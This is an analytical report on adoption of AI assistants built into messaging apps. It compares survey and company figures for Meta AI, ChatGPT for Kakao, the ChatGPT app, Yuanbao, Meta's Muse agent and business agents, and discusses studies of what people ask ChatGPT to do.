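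If 70% of American adults use at least one of Meta's apps, then four in five of those users never use Meta AI, or at least don't think they do. The survey came almost two years after Meta added the assistant to its apps' search bars in the US, but two months before the improved model arrived.

Pew's 14% is lower than the figure from the Reuters Institute's earlier survey, in which up to 28% of Americans had used Meta AI at some time. The wording probably explains most of the difference. Someone who tried the assistant twice in 2024 would fit the Reuters Institute's "used it once or twice" but might well say no when Pew asked whether they "ever use" it. Excluding the 12% who had used it only once or twice leaves at most 16% in the earlier survey, close to Pew's figure.

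Gottfried and colleagues also asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't. Six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy, and fewer than a third named not knowing how. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use one in the next year. A button in WhatsApp makes a chatbot easier to reach and try, but it gives uninterested people no reason to want one. These answers therefore support the existing-task explanation more than the placement explanation, although people predict their own habits badly and some may change their minds after trying an assistant.

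Young people are much less reluctant. In a survey of American teenagers by Pew Research Center (2026), 57% had used chatbots to search for information and 54% for help with schoolwork. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot, although the most popular ones have a minimum age of 13. Neither result shows how many used an assistant inside a social app.

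### The 4.5% retention estimate

A post in June 2026 put 30-day retention for Meta AI's separate app at 4.5%. The measurement firm behind the estimate, its method, and its definition of retention are unclear. The figure does not cover use of Meta AI inside WhatsApp or Instagram.

Firms that estimate app use typically collect data from a panel of people who have agreed to share it, then scale up the results to the whole population. This data can show that someone opened the Meta AI app on a certain day. When the same person opens WhatsApp, the data usually shows only that WhatsApp was open, whether they wrote to a friend or asked Meta AI for a recipe. The method therefore largely misses the use of Meta AI inside other apps, which is where most of its users use it.

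Even for the separate app, what 4.5% means depends on how the firm defined retention. Under the looser definition, more than 95% of new users had given up. The strict definition counts only people who used the app on the thirtieth day, so many more than 4.5% may have stayed. Someone who uses an assistant on three random days a month has a 10% chance of using it on a particular day. If everyone who stayed used it that often, 4.5% would mean that 45% of new users had stayed.

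The people who install the app are also an unusual group. Some want an assistant, but others need the app to set up Meta's smart glasses or want to watch the AI-made videos in Vibes. If many of them stop using it, they may have lost interest in the videos rather than the assistant. Retention could equally be higher in the app than in WhatsApp, because everyone using the app made some effort to install it. The estimate would be more informative alongside the same firm's figures for ChatGPT and Gemini, for people who installed all three apps in the same weeks.

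### Why surveys and company counts differ

In May 2025, a few weeks before the Reuters Institute's survey, Meta announced that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, or about a quarter of the people who use its apps. The survey's 9% is a weekly figure. Taking the highest possible monthly figure for each of the six countries gives an average of about 14%, so the different periods explain part of the gap. The remaining gap, between 14% and 25%, would be a little smaller if the survey had counted only people who use Meta's apps.

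The choice of countries could explain the rest of the gap. In Argentina, 33% of people used Meta AI at least monthly, while the average in the other five countries was at most 10%. If about two thirds of Meta's audience lived in countries where the assistant was as popular as in Argentina, the worldwide figure would be 25%. That is possible, because most of Meta's users live outside the rich countries that make up most of the survey. But Argentina had the highest AI use of the six, and nobody has shown that India or Indonesia resembles it.

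Unnoticed use could also explain the gap. Suppose 14% of Meta's audience use the assistant on purpose each month, and everyone else opens one of Meta's apps daily. The monthly total would reach 25% if each of the others triggered the assistant by mistake only about once every seven months. Few people would remember doing so, and even fewer would count it as using the assistant.

Poor memory of deliberate use is a weaker explanation. It would explain the whole gap only if more than four in ten people who chose to use Meta AI in a month forgot or denied it. People also over-report as well as under-report their use, as the French answers about AI in search suggest. The sample's known flaws do little to explain the gap either. Online panels over-represent educated people, who use AI slightly more, so they tend to raise the survey's figures. Leaving out teenagers lowers the figures, but there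 are too few teenagers for this to matter much.

The two explanations large enough to account for the difference have opposite implications for demand. If it comes from which countries were surveyed, hundreds of millions of people whom Western surveys miss are using Meta AI on purpose. If it comes from unnoticed use, many of the billion users don't know they are using it. Pollsters could help settle this without new figures from Meta by asking people to open WhatsApp during the interview and look for a conversation with Meta AI. Someone who denied using the assistant but found an exchange from last week could then say whether they had forgotten it or started it by mistake.

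## Comparisons: assistants inside a messenger and in their own apps

South Koreans can use ChatGPT in its own app or, since October 2025, inside KakaoTalk. This makes South Korea a better guide than Meta AI to how many people would still use a messenger's assistant if they had to open a separate app. Even an exact count of the people who use Meta AI on purpose would not show that. KakaoTalk averaged about 46 million monthly users in 2025, according to Financial News' *The app that beat KakaoTalk and was used by 93% of Koreans* (2026), and the ChatGPT app averaged about 10 million. If people simply used whichever version was easiest to reach, the one in KakaoTalk should have overtaken the app within a year.

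### One assistant in two places

Kakao launched ChatGPT for Kakao on 28 October 2025, with a button at the top of KakaoTalk's chat tab (Kakao, 2025). People can ask ChatGPT a question during a conversation and share the answer with friends. They can sign in with an OpenAI or Kakao account, or try the service without signing in. Kakao's chief executive, Shina Chung, told investors that the KakaoTalk version ran on GPT-5 and would receive new models at the same time as ChatGPT itself (call transcript in Alpha Spread, *Kakao Corp*, 2025).

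The model is therefore much the same in both places, but the KakaoTalk version comes with Kakao Tools, which connect ChatGPT to Kakao's maps, gift shop, booking service and music service. Someone who asks for cafés near a station can get a map with the answer. These tools should favour the version in the messenger.

The ChatGPT app's advantage was its head start. It already had 20.31 million monthly users in August 2025, up from 4.07 million a year earlier, according to WiseApp estimates reported in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Leads South Korea's Smartphone App Growth With 196.6% User Surge* (2025). The Koreans keenest on ChatGPT had installed it before Kakao offered it, so Kakao's new users had to come from people who had not installed the app or existing users who wanted ChatGPT in a second place.

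### Thirteen million sign-ups

Kakao's main public figure is the cumulative number of people who have signed up, which cannot fall.

| Reported in | Cumulative sign-ups | Other figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | More than 2 million | About 4 minutes a day per active user |
| February 2026 | 8 million | |
| May 2026 | More than 11 million | Monthly users nearly double the previous quarter's |
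| August 2026 | About 13 million | More than 6 messages and nearly 8 minutes a day per user |

The February figure comes from *AI 수익화의 원년* (김, 2026), a report for the brokerage Kyobo Securities. The report compares 8 million "users" with the 2 million at launch, who had accepted the terms and started using the service. The 8 million is therefore almost certainly a count of sign-ups too.

The first 2 million people signed up within ten days. Kakao then added about 6 million in three months, 3 million in the next three and 2 million in the three after that. Most of the people a new button could attract seem to have signed up early. By August the total equalled about 26% of KakaoTalk's monthly users. Kakao's own count of those users was 49.68 million, 정 (2026) reported in *카카오, 3분기 매출 2조867억·영업익 2403억원⋯카톡 광고·커머스 성장*. People have to accept terms deliberately, so stray taps should inflate the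 sign-up total less than they inflate Meta AI's monthly count. But the total still includes everyone who tried ChatGPT for Kakao once in November and never went back.

Chung said in May that people were entering a stage of "repeated, regular use", according to The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT for Kakao Surpasses 11 Million Subscribers* (2026). Her evidence was that monthly users had nearly doubled since the previous quarter and that messages per user had more than doubled, but she did not give the number of monthly users.

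The doubling of monthly users is weaker evidence of a growing habit than the rise in messages per user. The service existed for only the last nine weeks of the earlier quarter, while sign-ups were still climbing from zero. The average number of people signed up could easily have doubled from one quarter to the next, which would have doubled monthly users even if the share who came back stayed the same.

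*‘ChatGPT for Kakao’ Reaches 13 Million Users* (Lee, 2026) reports that the average time each user spent also doubled, from about 4 minutes a day in November to nearly 8 by the end of June. People may have found more to do with the assistant, but an average can also rise because casual users leave. Suppose 80 of 100 users spend 2.5 minutes a day and the other 20 spend 10, for an average of 4. If 73 of the casual users quit, the average rises to about 8, even though nobody who stayed spends more time. Kakao's monthly users were growing for at least part of this period, so departures can't be the whole explanation.

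In June 2026 Kakao also brought ChatGPT into the chats themselves. Kakao (2026) explained that someone first has to add the chatbot to a chat through a menu. The app then suggests commands such as "News", "Fortune" and "Popular Questions" above the typing field. The suggestions help people who can't think of anything to ask, and everyone in the chat sees the answers, so one keen user can introduce a whole group to the assistant. Little of the rise to 8 minutes can have come from the chatbot, because it had been available for only two weeks when the quarter ended.

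### How many people use it each month

The missing monthly figure for ChatGPT for Kakao must have been below 10 million in autumn 2026. In August, Chung said that more than 10 million people a month would be using AI services in KakaoTalk by the end of the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao*. That target covers all of the services together, including Kakao's own assistant, Kanana. On 5 November she said that Kakao could still reach it, as 박 (2026) reported in *카카오, AI 전략 새판…2028년 손익분기점 달성 목표*, so the services together had not yet reached 10 million monthly users.

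At least 3 million of the 13 million people who had signed up by August were therefore not using it in a given month. The true number is probably higher, because some of Kakao's AI users must use only Kanana or another service. However, Chung spoke in August of people "becoming accustomed" to AI services, which may mean that Kakao's count leaves out very light users. If so, the 3 million minimum is too high.

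*ChatGPT tops 18 million users in Korea* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT app had 18.76 million monthly users in October 2026, according to estimates by the tracking firm Mobile Index. The version in KakaoTalk had at most about 53% as many users, even though the messenger's audience was more than two and a half times the app's. The real gap is wider because Mobile Index leaves out people who use ChatGPT on the web.

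### Time spent

Kakao's average of eight minutes a day for the KakaoTalk version most likely covers only the people who used the service on a given day, while Mobile Index's average of 163 minutes a month for the ChatGPT app covers everyone who opened it that month. So although eight minutes a day would come to 240 minutes over a 30-day month, the figures probably don't show that people use the KakaoTalk version more heavily.

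Comparing the KakaoTalk version with the app requires knowing how many days a month people use the KakaoTalk version. If they use it on three days, as Meta AI's users did in August 2024, they spend 24 minutes a month on it. They would have to use it on about 20 days to match the monthly time spent in the app. Kakao could show how often people use it by publishing both daily and monthly user numbers.

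Total time can be compared without that information. Koreans spent 50.98 million hours in the ChatGPT app in October, or about 3.06 billion minutes. Even if ChatGPT for Kakao had 10 million monthly users and every one of them used it for 8 minutes on all 31 days, they would have spent 2.48 billion minutes on it, less than in the app. If 30% of them used it on an average day, which would be good stickiness for an assistant, the total would be about 740 million minutes, or a quarter of the app's. Time per user may have risen since June, but it would have to be far higher to close that gap.

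### The app kept growing

The KakaoTalk version may have taken users from the app. Two firms track the app by sampling smartphones, and their estimates differ widely.

| Month | Monthly users of the ChatGPT app, WiseApp | Monthly users of the ChatGPT app, Mobile Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 7.3 million | |
| August 2025 | 20.3 million | |
| October 2025 | | 13.0 million |
| Early 2026 | 22.4 million | 14.2 million |
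| September 2026 | 24.7 million | 18.0 million |
| October 2026 | | 18.8 million |

WiseApp's estimate for September 2026 is 37% higher than Mobile Index's, so only figures from the same firm show a trend. ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026) reports WiseApp's warning that its panel estimates may differ from actual use. WiseApp's figures cover only assistants with their own mobile apps, so they should not include ChatGPT use inside KakaoTalk.

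The ChatGPT app kept growing by both measures after October 2025. WiseApp's estimate of total time in the app had stayed between 2 and 3 billion minutes a month for seven months, then passed 3 billion in November, the first full month of the KakaoTalk version (Seo, 2026, *Should I Buy Samsung Electronics or Not?*). ChatGPT was also the most newly installed app in South Korea in the first half of 2026 (한, 2026, *'국민앱' 된 챗GPT, 상반기 신규 설치 1위*). Millions of people installed the app even though they could have opened ChatGPT in KakaoTalk with one tap.

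By WiseApp's figures, the number of users almost tripled between January and August 2025, then rose by only 10% in the next five months. Kakao may have reached some people who would otherwise have installed the app. A simpler explanation is that the app was running out of new people to attract, since about 40% of the country's smartphone users were already using it in August, by WiseApp's count.

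Some people who installed the ChatGPT app in 2026 may have tried ChatGPT in KakaoTalk first. If they then kept using it in the app, Kakao's figures understate the effect of placing ChatGPT in the messenger. OpenAI should be able to check this for people who link their accounts by counting how many first used ChatGPT in KakaoTalk and how many of those later moved to the app.

Many Koreans use more than one assistant, so the app's users and KakaoTalk's cannot be added together. The ten most popular AI apps had a combined 45.5 million users in September 2026, but these were only 30.8 million different people, who used an average of about one and a half of the apps each. Most ChatGPT users also still use Naver, the country's main search portal. About 91% of them used Naver's app in October, and that share had barely changed since the start of the year, according to 정 (2026), in *韓 챗GPT 이용자 10명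 중 9명은 네이버도 함께 이용*. However, one visit a month is enough to be counted, so they may be searching there less.

### Kakao's third-quarter results

Kakao could reach its target of 10 million without showing much demand for a general assistant. Kanana reads a chat's context on the user's phone and offers information unprompted. Depending on how Kakao defines an active user, someone who taps one of these suggestions could count the same as someone who consults ChatGPT every day. *카카오톡 AI가 먼저 말을 건다···챗GPT와 다른 길 가는 '카나나'* (유, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Kakao was also giving emoticons to people who signed up for Kanana. Free emoticons give people who use a messaging app a good reason to sign up even if they don't want the assistant.

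On the November call, Chung accepted the "painful" judgement that Kakao's AI services had spread more slowly in 2026 than the capital market expected (정, 2026, *카카오 "더 속도감 있게 AI 서비스 확대⋯매출 10% 이상 성장 달성 가능*). The services lost about 64 billion won in the quarter. Chung still set a goal of 20 million daily users by 2030, which is about 40% of KakaoTalk's present monthly audience and more than twice the number of people who were using the AI services each month.

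Kakao plans to get there by moving from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. In December it was due to start piloting Kanana Space, an agent that people open by swiping with two fingers anywhere in KakaoTalk. It can send messages, manage a calendar, transfer money and buy gifts. KakaoTalk's users already do most of these things in the app, so the new plan relies more on existing tasks than the ChatGPT button did. The plan also gives Kakao something the ChatGPT app can't easily copy.

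### Outside assistants on WhatsApp

WhatsApp allowed a different comparison, between several assistants in one messenger. Until January 2026, people could use ChatGPT and other outside assistants there, but they had to seek them out, while Meta AI was already in the search bar. People who used ChatGPT in WhatsApp chose it over an assistant that was easier to reach. This is good evidence that some people want an assistant in a messenger without being prompted, and that placement alone didn't determine which one they used. However, the assistants also differed in quality and reputation, and many people probably knew ChatGPT from elsewhere.

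Meta then barred other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp, which led to competition cases in Italy and the European Union. To appease the European Commission, Meta offered to let rivals back into WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months "for a fee" (Bonifield, Peters and colleagues, 2026, *Meta*).

The dispute suggests that rivals value access to WhatsApp, but it is only indirect evidence about demand. A competition authority examines whether Meta used its control of WhatsApp to favour its own assistant, which could be unlawful even if few people wanted any assistant there. Rivals also have reason to want access before demand is proven, in case it grows.

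The ban was a better test of what users wanted than the legal argument. On the day it took effect, everyone using ChatGPT in WhatsApp had to switch to Meta AI, open ChatGPT somewhere else or do without. If most of them switched to Meta AI, they cared more about having an assistant in the messenger than about which one it was; the reverse is true if they moved to ChatGPT's own app. Europe's later reopening is harder to interpret, because the fee might keep an assistant off WhatsApp even if people there wanted it.

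### Yuanbao and Doubao

In China, Tencent could promote its assistant Yuanbao through WeChat, an advantage that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, lacked for its rival Doubao. Both assistants have their own apps, but since April 2025 people have also been able to add Yuanbao as a WeChat contact and chat with it there. Because WeChat also sent people to Yuanbao's app, a single total for Yuanbao's users may combine those who use it in the messenger with those who use the app.

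Tencent also gave away cash through Yuanbao in early 2026, which makes the effect of WeChat hard to isolate. A person who opens an assistant to collect money counts as an active user that day, even if they ask it nothing. The people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to try Bing used it for searches they needed to make anyway, but someone collecting a gift from Yuanbao may learn very little about what it can do.

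A fair measure would compare Yuanbao's daily users before the gifts began and a month or two after they ended, then subtract Doubao's growth over the same period to remove any general rise in the use of assistants. Figures from the promotion itself would mostly reflect interest in the money.

### Worldwide totals

The three largest published totals come from assistants with very different placement.

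| Assistant | Users | Period | Date of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | Weekly | September 2026 |
| Gemini app | 1 billion | Monthly | October 2026 |
| Meta AI | More than 1 billion | Monthly | October 2025 |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which reports the company's weekly users "in all", so it may include a few people who use only OpenAI's other products. The second comes from PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Meta's figure is a year older than the others.

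ChatGPT has more users than Gemini, but the size of its lead depends on how often people use each assistant. The 200 million gap compares ChatGPT's weekly users (1.2 billion) with Gemini's monthly users (1 billion). Someone who uses an assistant on one day a month always appears in the monthly count but has only a 7 in 30 chance of appearing in the count for a particular week. Gemini's weekly total could therefore be anywhere from about 230 million, if all its users were like that, to a billion, if they all used it every week. ChatGPT's monthly total must be higher than 1.2 billion, by an unknown amount.

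The uncertainty is just as large for Meta AI. Suppose a billion people use it each month, on three days on average, as in 2024. If everyone used it on three random days, about 560 million people would use it in a given week. If 7% used it every day and the rest once a month, the weekly total would be about 290 million. Meta AI has probably gained more frequent users since 2024, but Meta has not published a weekly count.

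Growth rates are easier to compare, because they measure each company against its own earlier figure. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by up to 50% in the year to autumn 2026, from a little over 800 million. Gemini's monthly users rose by 54%, from 650 million. Google can promote Gemini on Android phones and in its search engine, yet Gemini grew only slightly faster than ChatGPT in percentage terms and probably added fewer people.

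### What placement adds

The Korean figures allow a rough comparison of how many people tried each version. People installed the ChatGPT app 16.57 million times in 2025, or about 1.4 million times a month, according to Mobile Index. ChatGPT for Kakao gained 13 million sign-ups in eight or nine months, or about 1.5 million a month. The measures differ, since one person can install an app on two phones. But sign-ups for the KakaoTalk version kept pace with installs of one of the country's fastest-growing apps, although the most interested people already had that app. A late second version of ChatGPT probably could not have done this without KakaoTalk's audience.

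The advantage is much less clear for sustained use. Assistants without a messenger have found regular users in South Korea. Anthropic's Claude grew from 139,000 monthly users to 2.1 million in the year to October 2026, according to Mobile Index, and those users spent an average of 111 minutes a month in the app. 최 (2026) reported in *한국인 1800만명 '챗GPT' 쓴다⋯사용시간은 2배↑* that A., an assistant from the mobile operator SK Telecom, lost 42.5% of its users over the same year, falling to 1.07 million. SK Telecom's large customer base was evidently not enough to keep them. These assistants differ in quality as well as distribution, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than comparing the two versions of ChatGPT.

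Putting an assistant in a messenger probably leads many more people to try it, especially people who would not install an assistant, but has much less effect on whether they keep using it. It may still help people who have a reason to return, for example by making it easy to share an answer with a friend. To measure that benefit, Kakao could report how many of the 2 million people who signed up in the first ten days were still using ChatGPT in KakaoTalk a year later, and OpenAI could report the same for people who installed the ChatGPT app around the same time.

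## Records of what people ask assistants to do

Even good retention figures would not show what people use assistants for. The largest public record of what people ask them to do comes from ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorts a random sample of messages by topic and purpose. Six of the seven researchers held positions at OpenAI. The study covers people who chose to open a standalone assistant, and Meta has not published anything similar for Meta AI.

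### How the study sorted messages

*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that researchers randomly drew 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the sample less precisely as 1.5 million conversations. All the senders were logged-in adults on free or paid consumer plans. The sample therefore leaves out schoolchildren, although more than half of American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork.

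Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to label each message, without any person reading them. The model received a prompt defining each category, along with up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a request like "make it shorter" could refer to an essay or a recipe. To check the model's labels, the researchers compared them with human judgements of messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share.

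This protects privacy, but outsiders can't compare the labels with the messages. A label also shows what a request was about, but not why the person made it. The last column below is an interpretation and does not come from the study.

| Topic | Share of messages | How people usually did this before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and health tips | 28.3% | Asked a teacher, friend or doctor, or looked for a guide |
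| Writing, including editing and translation | 28.1% | Wrote it themselves or asked someone to check it |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | Searched the web |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | Wrote the code or adapted an example |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Talked to a friend, kept a diary or did neither |

These figures are averages for the whole period, and the mix changed during it. Writing fell from 34% to 24% of messages in a year, while information seeking grew. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

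### How many were existing tasks?

About two thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied, according to a passage from the study quoted in National Review. These made up about 19% of all messages, and the user had usually begun the task without ChatGPT. Another 21% of messages sought information, so about 40% were for tasks with an obvious older method. The share is 78% if every message in the three largest topics counts as an existing task.

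The higher figure is probably too high. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a week of workouts may never have hired a trainer or looked for a plan, even though people have always wanted advice. Requests for edits can also be new, since a person who now asks for comments on an email might once have sent it without any. Researchers could learn more by asking a sample of users, straight after a request, what they would have done without the assistant. If most answered "nothing", ChatGPT would be creating tasks, which the topic labels do not show.

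Another test is whether people stopped using the older method, in this case Google search. By July 2025 people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 2.6 billion a day, which Slashdot puts at about one fifth of Google's daily traffic. People were looking for information in only about 550 million of those daily messages. Even if each had replaced a Google search, Google would have lost only about 4% of its searches. Normal growth in searching could easily hide a loss that small, so steady search totals would not show that people had kept their old habits.

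The percentages are also shares of messages rather than users, and some users send far more than others. The July 2025 total works out to about 26 messages a week per weekly user, or 3.7 a day. Evans cites a figure that four in five users sent fewer than three a day in 2025, so heavy users must raise the average, and their requests affect the percentages most.

Long conversations have a similar effect. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which draws on the Australian conversations in WildChat, reports an average of 3.13 turns for a tutoring conversation and 1.35 for a translation. In the OpenAI study, tutoring made up about 10% of messages and translation 4.5%. Dividing each share by the average number of turns suggests that people went to ChatGPT for a translation about as often as for tutoring. The Australian averages may not hold worldwide, but counting messages understates how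 often people use ChatGPT for quick tasks, which seem to be what they are most likely to bring to an assistant in a messaging app.

Independent researchers have begun to collect their own records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title, gathered conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and classified each one by the user's purpose, the topic and how the user interacted with the model. Because donors volunteer, they may differ from other users. But their conversations let researchers study use in more detail than OpenAI's broad published categories allow, and in countries more like those where most of Meta's users live.

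### Messages after six months

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows people from the date they signed up, so it can show whether they find more uses over time, which a single sample of messages cannot. After six months, they were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. On the face of it, this wider range of uses favours the capability argument over the existing-task argument.

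But the count of tasks is cumulative. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories and counts every category a person has ever used, so a person's count can never fall. Suppose someone asks for recipes and translations every month and, every second month starting with the first, also tries one new category that she never uses again. Her count rises from three after the first month to six after the seventh, even though she never uses more than three categories in a month.

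The rise in messages may reflect the survivor problem. As with the time people spent on ChatGPT for Kakao, an average that covers only the remaining users can rise simply because light users have left.

OpenAI's measure compares each person's latest 28 days with the same person's first 28, which partly protects it from distortion when light users quit. Their leaving won't raise the result if everyone who stays sends the same number of messages as before. But people who are finding more uses are also the most likely to stay, so quitting can still affect the result. Suppose 100 new users begin with two messages a day, then half quit and the other half go up to three. Those who stayed send 50% more messages, but the average across all 100 falls by 25% if the quitters count as zero.

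OpenAI excludes people who sent nothing in their first 28 days but does not specify how it treats people who quit later. If it counts them as sending zero messages, the 50% rise is strong evidence of growing use, because the people who stayed more than made up for those who left. If it drops them, the rise describes only the people who stayed.

Few people in the sample could have reached six months, because they opened their accounts between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, and the records ended on 31 May. The six-month result must therefore come from people who joined by around the beginning of December. ChatGPT also changed over those months, so long-standing users may have sent more messages in May than in November too. If so, part of the rise was unrelated to time since sign-up.

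The 2025 study's findings are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI summarised them as showing that groups of users who joined at the same time became more active. This could refer to a group's total messages or to the average among those still active. People leaving could raise the average but can only reduce the total. According to Slashdot's summary of press coverage, however, long-term users' activity levelled off from June 2025, and almost all recent growth came from new sign-ups. The study's data ended in July, so that plateau covers only a few weeks of summer, when students in many countries have less schoolwork.

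*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) followed individual participants over time. They began with a narrow set of topics and gradually added more, including health and mental health. These participants had used ChatGPT long enough to have a history to study, so this sample also leaves out people who quit early. Still, the result shows that some long-term users came to use ChatGPT for purposes other than those that first drew them to it.

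OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says people use ChatGPT for "increasingly recurring tasks". Recurring use would support the existing-task argument, but OpenAI does not report how often anyone repeated a request. A useful measure would be the share of people who made the same kind of request in each of their first six months.

### Muse

ChatGPT's records mostly concern answers and text. Muse, the agent Meta launched on 8 September 2026, provides some early evidence of what people will let an AI do for them. Meta offered it in the United States and Canada, in its own app and in WhatsApp. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that people message it in something like a text thread, and that Meta designed it to work on tasks for longer than a typical chatbot does. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also presents it as an agent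 that suggests ideas without being asked.

By about 1 October, more than 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. More than 4 million were using it in some way, so about a quarter of weekly users had not prompted it that week. Some may have been checking on a task they had set earlier, and others may only have opened a suggestion.

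On 21 October Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people had set up Muse and that about 25% of them used it on any given day. That implies about 2.5 million daily users, or less than 0.7% of the roughly 380 million people in the two countries.

Very different habits could produce 2.5 million daily users. If the same 2.5 million people used Muse every day and the other 7.5 million had stopped, it would have 2.5 million weekly users. If all 10 million used it on random days, one day in four, it would have about 8.7 million. The Information's figure of 4 million weekly users is between the two, but it dates from three weeks earlier, when fewer people had set Muse up.

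#### What six weeks can show

In *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying, "This is more than twice the level that Threads started at." In Eastmoney's translation, the comparison is about retention. Zuckerberg added that the level was also higher than Meta believed other AI apps had at the start.

Threads set a low standard. Within weeks of its launch in July 2023, the average time people spent in it had fallen from 19 minutes to 4 on iPhones and from 21 to 5 on Android phones, according to Fortune (2023). Zuckerberg didn't give the percentage of early users that either app kept. If Threads kept 10%, Muse kept more than 20%, and if Threads kept 30%, Muse kept more than 60%. Threads still went on to pass 500 million monthly users, so its poor start didn't predict its size three years later, and Muse's better start may be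 no more reliable a guide.

The call took place 43 days after the launch. Only people who had set up Muse by 21 September could have used it for 30 days, and they were its most eager customers. Six weeks is also too short to see whether someone who booked one holiday will come back to book the next.

Eastmoney reports that Zuckerberg said retention improved the longer early users had been using Muse. The survivor problem can also produce this pattern, because the people likely to leave do so early, and retention then rises even if nobody grows more attached to the product. For example, if half of all new users never quit, and each week half of the remaining others do, retention from one week to the next is 75% at first, then 83%, then 90%.

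He also credited Muse Wonder, Meta's newest model, with better answers, more activity and higher retention. Meta had released the model only nine days before the call, so unless it had tested Muse Wonder on some users earlier, it could not yet know whether the retention gain would last.

#### Shopping and other errands

Shopping was the most common use. More than a quarter of users did it, and the average order was above $200. That average includes travel, so a few large bookings could have raised it. Still, people were evidently buying a lot, because Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week. Zuckerberg named personal productivity and connecting Muse to email and calendars as other frequent uses.

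People already did all of these tasks before the launch. In 2015, testers of Facebook M, a free assistant, were already asking it to do similar errands. Retail experts in CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* call shopping through an agent a "natural evolution from search". The argument that people use Muse for existing tasks would have more support if bank or card records showed that people who bought through Muse also bought less from shops' own websites. The figures so far might also include impulse purchases, or purchases made mainly to test Muse.

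Muse is weaker evidence about placement. It reached the top of Apple's App Store, and many people must therefore have looked for it, but Meta has not reported how many used it in WhatsApp. All 10 million people also had to set it up, which takes more effort than tapping a search bar. These are good reasons to think Muse's users chose it more deliberately than Meta AI's users did, though there are far fewer of them.

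It is unknown how people would use Muse if they had to pay full price. Muse is expensive to run, and Zuckerberg said Meta was delaying a worldwide launch while it worked on the cost. He expected Meta to use computing power at least ten times more efficiently within a year. Most people will pay nothing. Meta will instead charge merchants a fee on sales and sell subscriptions to heavier users.

Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps. Those apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user. If Meta took 5% of each sale, a user would have to spend $6,000 a year through Muse for Meta to earn $300. At $200 per order, that is 30 orders a year, or more than one every two weeks. Subscriptions would reduce the number of orders needed, but the plan still depends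 on people shopping through Muse regularly.

Meta opened Muse to the European Union on 7 December. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) again leads with travel and shopping examples: booking a ski weekend in the Alps, finding clothes from saved Reels and buying handmade Christmas gifts in Berlin. Any new user total will include Europeans who could not use Muse in October. Meta would have to report separately on the first 10 million users to show whether they kept using Muse.

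### Agents that answer for businesses

People were already messaging businesses on Meta's apps before Meta introduced its business agents. In October 2025 they had more than 1 billion active threads a day with business accounts on those apps, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of that month's earnings call. They were asking about products or for help with something they had bought. A business agent answers these messages in place of an employee. The customer doesn't have to think of a use for AI or go anywhere new, and may not care who replies as long as the answer is right.

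Zuckerberg told investors that by July 2026 more than 1 million businesses were using Meta's agents each week to talk to customers or complete sales. He also said that hundreds of millions of small businesses use Meta's platforms. If that means at least 200 million, 1 million is about 0.5% or less. Meta had only just made the agents available worldwide on WhatsApp and Messenger, so the low share may mostly reflect how new they were.

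Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, gave one detailed example on the same call. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations, used an agent on WhatsApp to handle bookings from choosing a car to payment. A returning customer could book in as few as three messages. Over one month, daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than a year earlier, and the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help.

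Meta chose this case, so it is unlikely to be typical. Bookings may have moved to WhatsApp from Movida's website or telephone lines, or the whole company may have grown. A conversation without human help may also be unsuccessful, because the customer might give up before reaching an employee. Movida could have measured what the agent added by randomly assigning customers to the agent or to staff, then comparing total bookings.

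By contrast, the software behind Messenger bots in 2016 fulfilled only about 30% of requests in testing without human help. Customers already wanted to contact companies then, and the bots were inside a very popular messaging app, so an existing task and good placement were not enough. The 30% and 85% figures come from different companies and different kinds of request, but much of the gap must be due to better models. In these cases, capability seems to determine whether an assistant can do a task that people already have.

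However, the use of business agents doesn't show that customers want AI. Movida chose the agent, and people who messaged the company got it by default. A count of users would therefore partly measure exposure rather than demand. Better evidence would be how many customers asked for a person when the app offered one, and how many used WhatsApp again for their next booking.

### Companionship, images and uses that came later

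The records support the existing-task argument for most uses of assistants. People use them to edit their own text, look things up, shop and contact companies, all of which they did before they had assistants. The records give less support to the stronger claim that people adopt an assistant only for tasks they could have named in advance. The participants who gradually began to ask ChatGPT about their mental health may have had the same worries for years, but they had not set out to discuss them with a chatbot.

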